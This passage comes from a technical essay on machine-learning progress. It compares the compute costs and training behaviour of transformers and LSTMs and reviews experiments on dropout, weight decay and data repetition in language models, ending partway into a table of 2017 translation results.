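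*Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models* (2024) attributes Adam's advantage to the data instead. Most words in a language are rare, and plain gradient descent learns rare classes slowly in other architectures too. If this explanation is right, the need for Adam comes largely from language, and an LSTM should benefit from Adam as well. The gap between Adam and plain gradient descent may also be smaller than it seems. Gundlach and colleagues cite a 2025 study that nearly closed it with careful tuning, though they themselves found it almost impossible to scale up a transformer using plain gradient descent with batches of more than 128.

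### Operations per layer

Vaswani and colleagues compared the cost of attention and recurrence for n tokens and vectors of length d. Attention computes n² dot products of length d, so its cost grows as n²d. A recurrent layer multiplies a vector by a d × d matrix at each of n steps, which makes nd². The ratio of the two is n/d. Attention is cheaper when the text has fewer tokens than the vectors have numbers, and recurrence is cheaper when it has more. For d = 512:

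| Tokens (n) | Attention, n²d | Recurrence, nd² | Steps in sequence, attention / recurrence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.3 million | 13 million | 1 / 50 |
| 512 | 134 million | 134 million | 1 / 512 |
| 2,048 | 2.1 billion | 0.54 billion | 1 / 2,048 |
| 32,768 | 550 billion | 8.6 billion | 1 / 32,768 |

In 2017 a typical sentence was far shorter than 512 tokens, so attention looked like a bargain. But these formulas leave out constant factors and most of the block. The four matrices around attention take 4nd² multiplications and the feed-forward network another 8nd². The dot products and the weighted averages take n²d each. A whole block therefore needs

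12nd² + 2n²d

multiplications, compared with 8nd² for a standard LSTM layer of the same width, which has eight d × d matrices. The part that grows with n² overtakes the rest only when n exceeds 6d, or about 3,000 tokens at a width of 512 and 25,000 at a width of 4,096.

By this count, a transformer block always needs at least as many operations as an LSTM layer of equal width. So if transformers reach a given loss with fewer operations, they must learn more from each one. The usual explanations are parallel training, short paths between positions, and a memory that grows with the text.

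### Parallel training

Unlike an LSTM, an attention layer can process all the positions in a text at once, because all its inputs come from the layer below. This helps when a transformer is training or reading a prompt, but it still generates text one token at a time.

If step-by-step training were the LSTM's main handicap, an LSTM that trained in parallel should catch up. Danieli, Rodríguez and colleagues at Apple built one in *ParaRNN* (2025). They treat the hidden states at all positions as the unknowns in one large system of equations. The program guesses all the states, replaces the equations with a linear approximation around that guess, solves the approximation to get a new guess, and repeats. Solving it for n positions takes about log₂ n rounds, because the program can combine neighboring steps in pairs, then pairs of pairs. Three repetitions were enough, so 512 positions need about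 27 rounds instead of 512 steps. On real hardware, the method ran up to 665 times faster than the simple sequential version.

Danieli and colleagues then trained models with about 7 billion parameters on the same data. The LSTM reached a perplexity of 9.16, slightly better than the transformer's 9.55. Mamba2, a newer recurrent design that trains in parallel because its state update is linear, did best with 8.62.

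This suggests that slow training was a major reason recurrent networks fell out of favor, but the researchers did not use the classic LSTM. To make the equations tractable, they let each hidden unit depend directly only on its own past, not on the other units'. They also placed the LSTM in a transformer-style architecture, with feed-forward networks and residual connections, and added convolutions. Some of the benefit people credit to attention may come from these other parts of the transformer. Parallelism also cannot explain the transformer's whole advantage. Gundlach and colleagues compared transformers with plain one-layer LSTMs by number of operations, which excludes waiting time, and the transformers were still well ahead.

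### Short paths

Attention connects any two positions in a sequence in one step, avoiding the long chain of steps that makes gradients vanish in recurrent networks. Vaswani and colleagues argued that these short paths make relationships between distant positions easier to learn.

A short path can still carry a weak signal. In the three-token example, the derivative of the output at "slept" with respect to the value at "the" is the attention weight, 0.045. With equal weights over 100 tokens it would be 0.01, compared with 0.37 for an LSTM with its forget gate at 0.99. Over 1,000 tokens, attention has the larger derivative, 0.001 compared with 0.00004 for the LSTM. More importantly, attention can learn to put most of its weight on one distant token, and the derivative then stays large however far away that token is.

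*Why Self-Attention?* (Tang, Müller and colleagues, 2018) tested the argument on English–German translation. The researchers gave each model a correct German sentence and a copy in which the verb had the wrong number, like "is" in place of "are", and checked which one the model rated more probable. When more than ten words separated subject and verb, the transformer was right 97.1% of the time and the better of two recurrent models 96.3%. At distances of 13 words or more, that recurrent model did as well as the transformer or better. A convolutional network, which also has shorter paths than a recurrent one, scored 84.9%.

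Path length alone is therefore a poor guide to performance within a sentence. The transformer had a clearer lead in correctly translating words with several meanings, and Tang and colleagues suggest that its strength in translation was extracting meaning from context. They did not test distances of hundreds of tokens, where vanishing gradients would harm an LSTM most.

### Memory that grows with the text

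A transformer keeps the keys and values of all earlier tokens and can go back to any of them, whereas an LSTM has a state of fixed size. *Repeat After Me* (Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues, 2024) studied the benefit of this by asking models to copy strings. A state of b bits can distinguish at most 2^b texts, and a vocabulary of D tokens allows D^L strings of length L, so a fixed-state model cannot copy every string of length L once L × log₂ D is larger than b. A two-layer transformer can copy very long strings by finding where the last few tokens occurred before and outputting the token that followed them there.

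In experiments on copying strings of up to 300 letters, transformers needed about a hundredth as many examples as the best fixed-state model. An LSTM never learned the task. Lack of storage cannot be the reason, because 300 random letters contain only about 1,400 bits, which would fit into 45 ordinary 32-bit numbers. The LSTM apparently could not learn to use the space it had. It also had only 40 million parameters, compared with 160 million for the other models, because larger LSTMs proved hard to train.

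But a model with better recall does not necessarily have a lower loss. Jelassi and colleagues also tested trained language models on looking up numbers in a phone book supplied in the prompt. Pythia, a family of transformers, clearly beat Mamba models of similar size, even though the Mamba models had lower perplexity on ordinary text, much of which evidently does not require exact recall.

The transformer's growing memory also takes up a lot of space. In *Olmo Hybrid*, Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026) calculate that one standard attention layer with 32 heads stores 512 mebibytes for a text of about 32,000 tokens, while one of their recurrent layers stores about 1 mebibyte. They also describe transformers as weak at state tracking, such as working out the value of a variable after a long series of updates. This takes many computations in sequence, and a transformer can perform only as many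 as it has layers. In their tests, the transformer's accuracy fell quickly as the series grew longer, while a modern recurrent network stayed nearly perfect. The results were reversed when the task was to look up one item in a long list.

Many developers now combine attention with recurrent layers. Merrill and colleagues kept attention in every fourth layer of a 7-billion-parameter model and used recurrent layers elsewhere. The hybrid matched the loss of a closely comparable transformer with 35% fewer tokens and operations, a compute-equivalent gain of about 1.5. Recent Qwen and Kimi models from China are also hybrids, and *Balancing Memory Pathways* (2026) reports that hybrids often match or beat pure transformers with relatively few attention layers. *Comparing Transformers and Hybrid Models at the Token Level* (2026) found that the hybrid did better overall, especially on content words,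 but that the transformer did about as well where the next token repeats earlier text. A model therefore benefits from direct access to the whole text but does not need it in every layer.

### Fewer operations or faster operations

The transformer also suits graphics processors (GPUs), which are fastest at multiplying large matrices, partly because fetching a weight from memory can take longer than using it. At each step, an LSTM applies its recurrent weights to one token from every sequence in the batch. With 32 sequences of 500 tokens, it uses each of those weights 32 times per step, while a transformer can apply each weight to all 16,000 tokens at once.

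This is a different kind of gain from needing fewer operations. Training time is roughly

time = C/(R × u)

where C is the number of operations, R is the most the hardware can perform per second, and u is the fraction of that speed it actually achieves. A method can save time by lowering C or by raising u. Compute-equivalent gain counts only a lower C. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), for instance, estimates compute from parameters and tokens, so the speed of the hardware never enters.

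A model can need fewer operations per sentence than the transformer and still run more slowly. In an experiment at Google, Chen, Firat and colleagues (2018, *The Best of Both Worlds*) added several of the transformer's techniques, including layer normalization and multiple attention heads, to a recurrent translation model, which then translated slightly better than the transformer. The forward pass took 28.1 billion operations per sentence pair for the recurrent model and 31.2 billion for the transformer, but each GPU processed 30 pairs a second with the recurrent model and 50 with the transformer. Multiplying these figures gives 0.84 and 1.56 trillion forward-pass operations per second, so the transformer performed about 1.85 times as many on each GPU.

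On English–French translation, both models finished training after a little over eight passes through the data. The transformer used about 8% more operations, so it was no improvement by that measure. But it trained on 16 GPUs for five days, while the recurrent model needed 32 GPUs for the same time. The ratio of 1.85 is rough, because the models batched their data differently and a larger group of GPUs spends more time exchanging gradients.

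Comparisons of published training compute can mix savings in operations with better use of the hardware. Vaswani and colleagues reported training compute in FLOP, but estimated it by multiplying training time, the number of GPUs and an assumed speed for each type of GPU. For their smaller model, 12 hours × 8 GPUs × 9.5 trillion operations per second gives the 3.3 × 10^18 FLOP they list. With this method, a model that left its chips idle half the time would appear to have used twice as many operations as it did.

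FlashAttention, a later advance, speeds up training by computing attention with less traffic to and from the GPU's memory. Gundlach and colleagues point out that it leaves the FLOP count unchanged, so its compute-equivalent gain is 1, but developers can use the time they save for a longer run or a larger model. Similarly, in the translation experiment, a team with a fixed number of GPUs and a fixed deadline could have performed 1.85 times as many training operations by choosing the transformer. Anyone who measured progress by compute-equivalent gain would have attributed that increase to scale.

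## Early experiments on dropout, 2012 to 2017

Dropout became standard because researchers found that networks trained with it had lower error on new examples than networks trained without it. Hinton and colleagues (2012) and Srivastava and colleagues (2014) tested it on handwritten digits, photographs, speech and news articles, and it helped on every dataset. But in several of these comparisons, the two networks also differed in other ways.

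| Task | Training examples | Error without dropout | Error with dropout | Relative reduction | Other differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 60,000 | 1.35% | 1.05% | 22% | None reported |
| TIMIT (speech sounds) | 1.1 million frames | 22.7% | 19.7% | 13% | Learning rate |
| Reuters (news topics) | 201,369 | 31.05% | 29.62% | 5% | None reported |
| Street View (house numbers) | About 600,000 | 3.95% | 2.55% | 35% | Baseline was the best network without dropout |
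| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 50,000 | 16.6% | 15.6% | 6% | Dropout network had an extra layer |
| ImageNet (1,000 kinds of object) | 1.3 million | 48.6% | 42.4% | 13% | Dropout network had two extra layers |

### Comparisons on the same network

The cleanest results are for MNIST. The 2012 paper reported that dropout cut the errors on 10,000 test images from 160 to about 110, but the 160 came from another group's network. In 2014 Srivastava and colleagues trained one design with several methods of limiting overfitting, tuning each on held-out images. Adding dropout lowered the error from 1.62% to 1.25% with weight decay, and from 1.35% to 1.05% with a cap on the total size of the weights entering each unit. Switching from weight decay to the cap, without dropout, therefore achieved nearly half of the fall from 1.62% to 1.05%, so comparing only those two figures would overstate the effect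 of dropout.

They also trained six networks of different depths and widths with and without dropout, keeping all other settings fixed. The error curves formed two separate groups, one with dropout and one without, so the benefit did not depend on one particular design. Hinton and colleagues took five networks whose starting weights came from an older, unsupervised learning method and finished training each with and without dropout. Every dropout run made fewer errors (77 to 83) than every standard run (88 to 103), so random variation between runs cannot explain the benefit either.

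When only dropout changes, the difference in error is its causal effect for that network and dataset. The effect may differ with a larger network or more data. We can't tell from the table how it changes with the amount of data, because the tasks and networks differ too. Srivastava and colleagues suggest that dropout helped little on the Reuters articles because there were enough of them to make overfitting mild. However, dropout reduced error most, in relative terms, on house numbers, which had three times as many examples.

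### ImageNet and AlexNet

The networks for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet were convolutional, meaning they applied the same small filters at every position in an image. This weight sharing limits overfitting. Fully connected layers, in which every unit receives every output of the layer below, have many more weights and overfit more easily.

According to an appendix to the 2012 paper, the ImageNet network with dropout had two extra fully connected layers of 4,096 units, which Hinton and colleagues left out of the baseline because they caused serious overfitting without dropout. The fall in error from 48.6% to 42.4% therefore came from dropout and the extra layers together. Neither would have achieved it alone, since the layers made the network worse without dropout. Training took about four days with dropout and two without.

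Later that year, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2012) described the network now known as AlexNet in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*. It had 60 million parameters and five convolutional layers, and used dropout in two fully connected layers. They reported that the network overfitted substantially without dropout, and that dropout roughly doubled the number of training iterations it needed. AlexNet won the 2012 ImageNet competition. Top-5 error is the share of images for which the right label is not among a model's five best guesses. Srivastava and colleagues give AlexNet's as about 16%, compared with about 26% for the best systems based on older vision methods.

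AlexNet's ten-point lead doesn't isolate the effect of dropout, because the systems it beat were not neural networks trained in the same way. AlexNet combined dropout with more than a million labeled images, a large network and GPUs fast enough to train it. It also trained on altered copies of the images, such as mirror images, which also reduce overfitting.

On the 2010 version of the ImageNet task, the first dropout network had an error of 42.4% and AlexNet 37.5%. Both used dropout in their fully connected layers, so the 4.9-point improvement came mainly from other changes. Adding dropout and two layers to an earlier network had reduced the error by 6.2 points, which is not much more. A network of AlexNet's design probably needed dropout to work well on 1.3 million images, but dropout alone was far from enough.

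### Changing the amount of training data

Srivastava and colleagues tested how dropout's benefit depends on the amount of data by training the same network on random sets of 100, 500, 1,000, 5,000, 10,000 and 50,000 MNIST images. The network had three hidden layers, of 1,024, 1,024 and 2,048 units, and about 4 million weights. They trained it on each set with and without dropout, using a dropout rate of 0.5 in the hidden layers and 0.2 for the input pixels.

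Dropout did not help with 100 or 500 images, because the network could memorize them even with dropout. With 100 images, it had 40,000 weights per image. As the sets grew, the gain from dropout rose to a peak and then declined. With 50,000 images, the network had only about 80 weights per image and overfitted less even without dropout.

This is early evidence that the benefit of dropout varies, even for one network and one task. The experiment measured the gain in percentage points, so the later decline may partly reflect the fall in the error itself. A method that always removes a quarter of the errors lowers the error by 2.5 points when it starts at 10%, but by only 0.4 points when it starts at 1.6%. On the full MNIST training set, dropout still removed more than a fifth of the errors in the same network.

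The experiment also used the same network and dropout rate for every training set size. A smaller network might have done better on 100 images, and a lower dropout rate might have done better on 50,000. Even the largest set was small for the amount of training. In their 2012 MNIST experiments, Hinton and colleagues trained for 3,000 epochs, so they used each example 3,000 times rather than once.

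### Batch normalization

In *Batch Normalization*, Ioffe and Szegedy (2015) proposed a method that became a partial replacement for dropout in vision. It works like layer normalization but takes the mean and standard deviation of each unit's input over the current batch, instead of across the units for a single example.

Batch normalization was designed to speed up training. An ImageNet network that used it matched the original network's accuracy in one-fourteenth of the training steps. It also reduced overfitting, in some cases enough to make dropout unnecessary. One likely reason is that an image's normalized values depend on the other images in its batch, which adds some noise, as dropout does. Image networks could therefore get part of dropout's benefit from batch normalization, without the longer training that dropout required.

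### Why dropout first failed in recurrent networks

Applying dropout to a recurrent network is harder because the network reuses its hidden state at every step. If the network stores a fact in one number of its hidden state, and dropout clears each number with probability 0.5 at every step, the fact has about a one in a thousand chance of surviving ten steps. Noise that is useful in a three-layer network can therefore destroy the memory of a recurrent network that reads hundreds of words.

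Zaremba, Sutskever and Vinyals (2014), in *Recurrent Neural Network Regularization*, solved this by applying dropout only to the connections between layers, not to those between time steps. In a network with L layers, information from an input word then passes through dropout L + 1 times on its way to a later prediction, whether the word is 5 or 50 steps back. Another group had independently found the same solution for handwriting recognition.

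This left the recurrent weights without protection against overfitting, which later methods added. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *A Theoretically Grounded Application of Dropout in Recurrent Neural Networks*, used their Bayesian account of dropout to argue for drawing one mask per sequence and reusing it at every step. A dropped unit is then absent for the whole sequence, while the other units keep their contents. *Recurrent Dropout without Memory Loss* (2016) instead applied dropout to the new content entering the LSTM's cell state, so the old content stayed intact.

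### Results on the Penn Treebank

The standard test was the Penn Treebank, a collection of newspaper text with about 929,000 training words. The best LSTM that Zaremba and colleagues could train without dropout had a test perplexity of 114.5. With dropout, they reached 82.7 with a medium network and 78.4 with a large one. But the network without dropout had only 200 units per layer because larger ones overfitted, while the medium network had 650 and the large one 1,500. Gal and Ghahramani later trained the two larger networks without dropout, stopping when performance on held-out text got worse.

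| Where dropout applies | Perplexity, 650 units per layer | Perplexity, 1,500 units per layer |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 121.7 | 127.4 |
| Between layers, new mask at each step | 82.7 | 78.4 |
| Also on recurrent connections, one mask per sequence | 79.7 | 75.0 |

The last row also includes dropout on whole words and a tuned weight decay, so the extra gain is not due to the masks alone.

The large network did worse than the medium one without dropout but better with it. The first two rows show that dropout lowered the loss by 0.39 in the medium network and 0.49 in the large one. Dropout similarly made the extra layers worthwhile on ImageNet. A developer without dropout could not have matched these results by using more compute to train a larger network, so the compute-equivalent gain is undefined for that approach.

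Compute can also go into training several networks and averaging their predictions. Zaremba and colleagues averaged ten of the small LSTMs trained without dropout and reached a perplexity of 80.0, between the perplexities of their medium and large dropout networks. Each small LSTM took two to three hours to train on a GPU, so ten took 20 to 30 hours. The medium dropout network took about half a day and the large one a full day. Dropout therefore reduced GPU time by at most a factor of about 2.5 compared with averaging, and possibly not at all. Small networks tend to leave more of a GPU idle, so the saving in FLOP was probably smaller. In image captioning, too, ten averaged models without dropout did at least as well as one model with it. Dropout's advantage in these cases was that users had to run only one network.

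Dropout also helped a large model trained on much more data. For English–French translation, with 304 million English and 340 million French words, it raised the score on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, from 25.9 to 29.0. The best dropout rate was only 0.2, compared with 0.5 and 0.65 for the two Penn Treebank networks. The translation model had vocabularies of 160,000 and 80,000 words and used 1,000 numbers for each word, so its word vectors alone had 240 million parameters.

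### Tuning and the apparent gains of new architectures

By 2017, researchers had published several recurrent designs that seemed clearly better than the LSTM. The large LSTM from 2014 had a perplexity of 78.4 on Penn Treebank. A recurrent highway network, which updates its state several times per word, reached 65.4, and a design found by automated search reached 62.4.

Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017), in *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, tested whether these leads came from the designs. They gave each design the same number of parameters and used an automated tuner to choose the learning rate, weight decay, several dropout rates and the division of parameters between word vectors and recurrent layers. With 24 million parameters, the LSTM reached 58.3, the automatically found design 59.7 and the highway network 62.2. The highway network had previously led the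 LSTM by 13 points and was now about 4 points behind it. They estimated from repeated runs that a difference of 1.0 was reliable.

Dropout accounts for part of the LSTM's improvement. Removing the dropout on its recurrent state raised perplexity from 58.3 to 64.5, and doing the same to the highway network raised it from 62.2 to 71.7. Using the same word vectors for input and output, which saves parameters, lowered the LSTM's perplexity by about 5 points. On a larger collection of 90 million characters, where overfitting mattered least, the LSTM and the highway network tied when both had 46 million parameters.

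The right settings also depended on the data. An LSTM with settings tuned for the Penn Treebank had a perplexity of 76.3 on WikiText-2, a set of Wikipedia articles about twice as large. Tuning on WikiText-2 lowered this to 65.9. This improvement was larger than many papers reported for a new architecture, but tuning took about 1,500 trials for a single four-layer LSTM. A compute-equivalent gain based only on the final training run leaves out the compute used in those trials.

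In parallel work, Merity, Keskar and Socher (2017, *Regularizing and Optimizing LSTM Language Models*) reached a perplexity of 57.3 on the Penn Treebank with a standard three-layer LSTM. Their method set random recurrent weights, rather than whole units, to zero and kept the same weights at zero for an entire pass through a sequence. Without this step, perplexity rose to 68.9, the largest increase from removing any single component. They did not retune the other settings after removing it, so stronger dropout elsewhere might have made up some of the difference. The main training run lasted 750 epochs on fewer than a million words.

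## Dropout when training text is plentiful and when it is scarce

The best LSTM language models of 2017 were trained on the same text hundreds of times, and they overfitted without strong dropout. Large language models are trained on most of their text only once or a few times. Srivastava and colleagues found in 2014 that dropout helped less with handwritten digits once the training set was large enough. When text is plentiful, dropout makes language models worse.

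### From many epochs to one

Early transformer language models also repeated their data. In *One Epoch Is All You Need*, Komatsuzaki (2019) reports that OpenAI trained its first GPT model for 100 epochs and Google trained BERT for 40, and argues that the repetition wasted compute because developers could easily collect more web pages. Komatsuzaki trained a 45-million-parameter transformer for 65,000 steps, either once through 450 million tokens or ten times through 45 million, and tested each setup without dropout and with dropout at a rate of 0.1.

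With fresh text and no dropout, the model took about 20,000 steps to match the best loss of the ten-epoch runs. All four models were the same size, so this reduced compute by a factor of 3.3, mainly because the text was fresh. Dropout raised the loss on fresh text, and higher rates raised it more. With dropout on, the model learned at about the same speed whether the text was new or repeated, which suggests that dropout did prevent memorization, though there was none to prevent when the text was new.

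Developers of large models made the same choice. Xue, Fu and colleagues (2023), in *To Repeat or Not To Repeat*, report that GPT-3, PaLM, Gopher, Chinchilla and LLaMA did not use dropout. Among models with over 10 billion parameters, they found one exception, Galactica, a 120-billion-parameter model for science that used dropout and trained for four epochs on 106 billion tokens.

### Testing dropout on fresh text

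Most developers had abandoned dropout before anyone tested the decision thoroughly. In *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining*, Liu, Bauer and Manning (2025) trained two kinds of transformer for a single epoch. They trained BERT, which fills in masked words, on a 10-billion-token sample of web text with dropout rates of 0 and 0.1. They trained Pythia, which predicts the next token, at 160 million and 1.4 billion parameters on a mixed collection called the Pile, mainly comparing rates of 0 and 0.3.

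| Test | Models | Result without dropout |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on held-out text | BERT and Pythia | Lower |
| BLiMP: prefer the grammatical sentence in a pair | Pythia | Higher score |
| SQuAD: find the answer to a question in a passage | BERT, after fine-tuning | Higher score |
| MNLI: judge whether one sentence follows from another | BERT, after fine-tuning | Slightly higher score |
| Changing a stored fact with MEND | BERT | More successful after enough pretraining |
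| Changing a stored fact with ReFT | BERT | No significant difference |

The harm increased with the dropout rate. In a separate comparison on the larger Pythia model, a rate of 0.15 was less harmful than 0.3, but the model still learned more slowly and less steadily than with no dropout. For the SQuAD and MNLI tests, Liu and colleagues used dropout when fine-tuning every model, because fine-tuning made two or three passes over a small dataset. The advantage on those tests therefore came only from omitting dropout during pretraining.

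They also tested early dropout, which a different group, led by Zhuang Liu, had proposed in 2023 to reduce underfitting. The method applies dropout at the start of training and then switches it off. In their test, a Pythia model trained with dropout for the first 35% of the run still ended up worse than one trained with no dropout.

The editing tests are relevant to the co-adaptation theory. MEND turns the gradient for a new fact into a small change to the weights, while ReFT adjusts the model's internal vectors and leaves the weights unchanged. Liu and colleagues suggest that dropout makes a network store several independent copies of a fact, which are harder for MEND to change all together. This is a hypothesis, since they did not locate the copies.

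One limitation is that the 1.4-billion-parameter model was trained with only four sequences per batch. Its gradients were noisy even without dropout, so the noise from dropout may have hurt it more than it would hurt a model trained with large batches. The result agrees in direction with Komatsuzaki's, but neither experiment used a model with more than 1.4 billion parameters.

Gundlach and colleagues checked whether an LSTM also does better without dropout on fresh text, because an unsuitable dropout rate would have made their comparison with transformers unfair. They trained a small LSTM, with a hidden state of 64 numbers, on web text. Its best loss was 6.5 with the dropout settings that Melis and colleagues had recommended in 2017, and 5.9 without dropout. They tuned the learning rate for both versions, so a poor choice there does not explain the gap.

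A loss difference of 0.6 is large. With an irreducible loss of 1.9, the reducible loss was 4.6 with dropout and 4.0 without it. If the LSTM's fitted scaling exponent of 0.067 applies at this size, the model with dropout would need

(4.6/4.0)^(1/0.067) ≈ 8

times as much compute to catch up, which gives dropout a compute-equivalent gain of about 1/8. This is only a rough estimate, because such a small model lies below the range of the fit. The settings also came from larger LSTMs that trained for many epochs on small datasets. A milder rate would probably have cost less.

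### How much repetition makes a difference

Training on the same text more than once has become common again. *Entropy-Guided Token Dropout* (2025) describes this multi-epoch training as prevalent, particularly because developers repeat high-quality data more than other data. A few repetitions, however, cause little overfitting.

Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured this with transformers of 23 to 361 million parameters. They trained each for up to 16 epochs and compared it with a model of the same size trained on an equal number of fresh tokens. The extra loss from repetition, in bits per byte of text, was roughly

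ΔL = 0.0203 · z^1.07, where z = (R − 1)N/U

Here R is the number of epochs, N the number of parameters and U the number of unique tokens. A model with 70 billion parameters that reads 700 billion tokens twice has z = 0.1 and an extra loss of about 0.002. A model with 0.6 billion parameters that reads 3 billion tokens 120 times has z ≈ 24 and an extra loss of about 0.6. These examples go beyond the tested model sizes and epoch counts, but their extra losses differ by a factor of several hundred.

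If dropout helps only by undoing the harm of repetition, it can gain at most ΔL. This is almost nothing in the first example, where dropout still slows learning, but a lot in the second.

The amount of training also matters. Chai and Xiong found that a second epoch helped nearly as much as the same amount of fresh text. Repeated tokens fell to half the value of fresh ones after about 2.7 × (D/N)^0.24 epochs, where D is the number of training tokens, including repeats, and N is the number of parameters. That is between five and six epochs at 20 tokens per parameter, and about ten at 300.

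They also tested BPE-dropout, which randomly changes how words split into tokens, so that a repeated passage looks slightly different each time. Unlike standard dropout, it does not switch off any units. It helped only when the text was repeated many times. Chai and Xiong cite a 2026 report from the developers of the ERNIE models as an example of BPE-dropout being used in large-scale pretraining.

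### Dropout on repeated text

Xue and colleagues tested dropout on fresh and heavily repeated text. They trained T5, a transformer with an encoder and a decoder, to fill in missing text in web pages. Every run processed the same total number of tokens. The table gives the share of missing tokens in held-out text that the model predicted correctly.

| Training text | Without dropout | With dropout | Change in points |
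|---|---|---|---|
| 34 billion tokens, seen once | 64.5% | 63.6% | −0.9 |
| 134 million tokens, seen 256 times | 61.7% | 62.9% | +1.2 |

Dropout therefore hurt the model on fresh text but helped it on repeated text, where it recovered 1.2 of the 2.8 points that the model had lost by training on so little unique text. More unique text would have helped more than dropout did.

The benefit also depended on the stage of training. In a run with a larger T5 model, Xue and colleagues left dropout off for the first 33,000 steps (16 of the 256 epochs), then turned it on at a rate of 0.1. The model learned faster at first than one trained with dropout throughout, and performed about as well at the end. This schedule is the reverse of early dropout, and it makes sense when overfitting is the problem, because a model cannot overfit repeated text until it has seen it several times.

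Larger models needed more dropout. At a rate of 0.1, the accuracy of the largest dense model, with 2.8 billion parameters, still fell slightly late in training. Rates of 0.2 and 0.3 worked best. Testing five rates on this model would have cost about $37,000 in rented computing, so Xue and colleagues first tuned the rate on a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. That model had a similar number of parameters but needed about a third of the operations, and the same rates worked best. They also found that overfitting depended on the number of parameters and hardly at all on the number of operations per token.

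They concluded that dropout was the only common regularization method that helped much. But they tried weight decay only on top of dropout, and that run became unstable and failed, so their experiments do not show how well weight decay works alone.

### Dropout compared with weight decay and ensembles

Gao, Luo and colleagues (2025) compared weight decay with dropout in *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?*. They trained a 0.6-billion-parameter transformer for 120 epochs on 3 billion tokens. With the usual weight decay of 0.1 and no dropout, the model's loss on held-out text began to rise after about 28 epochs. They then tried a weight decay of 0.5 and, separately, a dropout rate of 0.1 in the feed-forward layers. The table shows accuracy on six benchmarks, including LAMBADA, in which the model predicts the last word of a passage.

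| Method | Average of all six | LAMBADA | Average of the other five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual weight decay, no dropout | 46.8% | 44.1% | 47.4% |
| Weight decay of 0.5 | 50.0% | 50.8% | 49.8% |
| Dropout rate of 0.1 | 51.3% | 56.6% | 50.2% |

Dropout and weight decay both clearly helped. Dropout's lead came mostly from LAMBADA, and on the other five benchmarks the gap was only about half a point. Dropout's placement also mattered. In the attention layers, a rate of 0.1 stopped the loss from rising but did little to improve benchmark scores. In the feed-forward layers, a rate of 0.3 also worked well, but 0.5 was too high.

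Dropout may have won partly because weight decay was too weak. Results were still improving as weight decay increased to 0.5, the highest value Gao and colleagues tried, so the best value may be higher. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, trained on only 200 million tokens and found that the best weight decay was 1.6 for a model with 300 million parameters and 3.2 for larger models. The latter is about 30 times the usual value. The two experiments used different amounts of data and numbers of epochs, so 3.2 might not suit Gao and colleagues' model.

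Kim and colleagues studied how low the loss can go with limited text but unlimited compute. With the usual weight decay, adding epochs or parameters eventually raised the loss, and the lowest they reached was about 3.75. With much stronger weight decay, the loss kept falling as models grew, and the fitted curve approached 3.43.

Kim and colleagues lowered the loss further with ensembles, training several 300-million-parameter models separately and averaging their predictions. As the number of models grew, the loss approached 3.34, or 3.27 when each model trained for longer with less weight decay. Using larger models as well lowered the estimated limit to 3.17, which the usual recipe would need 5.17 times as much unique text to reach. These limits are extrapolations, but an ensemble they trained, of five 1.4-billion-parameter models, was already equivalent to using 3.75 times as much text.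 In similar experiments, *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining* (2026) reports that ensembling suppressed the late rise in loss and moved the best stopping point to a later epoch.

If dropout works partly by averaging many subnetworks, it might provide some of an ensemble's benefit with much less compute. These experiments did not test this, because they did not compare the ensembles with well-tuned dropout. The compute needed to run an ensemble is less of a drawback than it seems. Kim and colleagues trained a single 300-million-parameter model on text generated by an ensemble of eight, and it kept 83% of the improvement.

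Other recent methods add noise to the input text instead of the hidden units. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, trained a 150-million-parameter model on 75 million tokens. Without noise, its loss reached a minimum of 4.015 at epoch 16. Replacing 15% of the input tokens with random ones lowered the minimum to 3.841 and moved it to epoch 28. But they used a weight decay of only 0.033, and stronger weight decay might have achieved some of the same gain.

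In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) used 100 million tokens of text to compare an ordinary transformer with a diffusion language model, which learns by filling in randomly masked tokens. At the usual weight decay, the diffusion model had a loss of 3.60 and the ordinary transformer 3.88. With strong weight decay, the diffusion model's loss fell to 3.48 and the ordinary transformer's to 3.42, so most of the apparent advantage of random masking had come from a poorly regularized baseline.

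Masking still helped a little on top of strong weight decay. Xu and colleagues added a second prediction task on a masked copy of each passage, which lowered the loss of a 1.4-billion-parameter model from 3.347 to 3.317. They estimate that the method helps about as much as having 1.3 times as much unique text. It uses more compute per step because it needs a second forward pass.

### Why dropout has no single compute-equivalent gain

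Dropout's compute-equivalent gain is below 1 on fresh text, but the small LSTM's value of about 1/8 is extreme because its dropout settings were so unsuitable.

On heavily repeated text, the gain can be undefined. Kim and colleagues' usual recipe could not get below a loss of 3.75, for example, so the gain would be undefined for any method that did. The factor by which unique text would have to increase is a more useful measure here, but Gao and colleagues' benchmark scores do not provide it for dropout.

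Between these cases, dropout has a gain of 1 at some point, meaning it neither helps nor hurts. That point depends on the number of epochs, the size of the model, the amount of unique text and the other methods in use. Strong weight decay, for example, leaves less overfitting for dropout to prevent. Whether dropout helps can also change within a single run. Xue and colleagues' model did better without dropout in the early epochs but needed it later.

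The gain from dropout could therefore rise again for large language models. Kim and colleagues cite estimates that the compute used for pretraining grows fourfold a year, while the supply of web text grows by only 3%. If developers respond by training on the same text many more times, a dropout rate that wastes compute today could become useful.

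## Early experiments on the transformer, 2017 to 2023

Researchers could test dropout by training the same network with and without it. The transformer was harder to test because its first version came with new training methods, and the models it was compared with were built by other groups, which had trained them differently and on other hardware.

### The 2017 translation results

Vaswani and colleagues trained two sizes of transformer on 4.5 million English–German and 36 million English–French sentence pairs. They measured quality with BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 based on how many short word sequences the output shares with a human translation.

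The table includes the earlier systems with scores and compute listed for both languages. One of these, Google's GNMT, had eight LSTM layers in the encoder and eight in the decoder, according to *MLPerf Training Benchmark* (2019).

| System | Type | BLEU, English–German | Training FLOP | BLEU, English–French | Training FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
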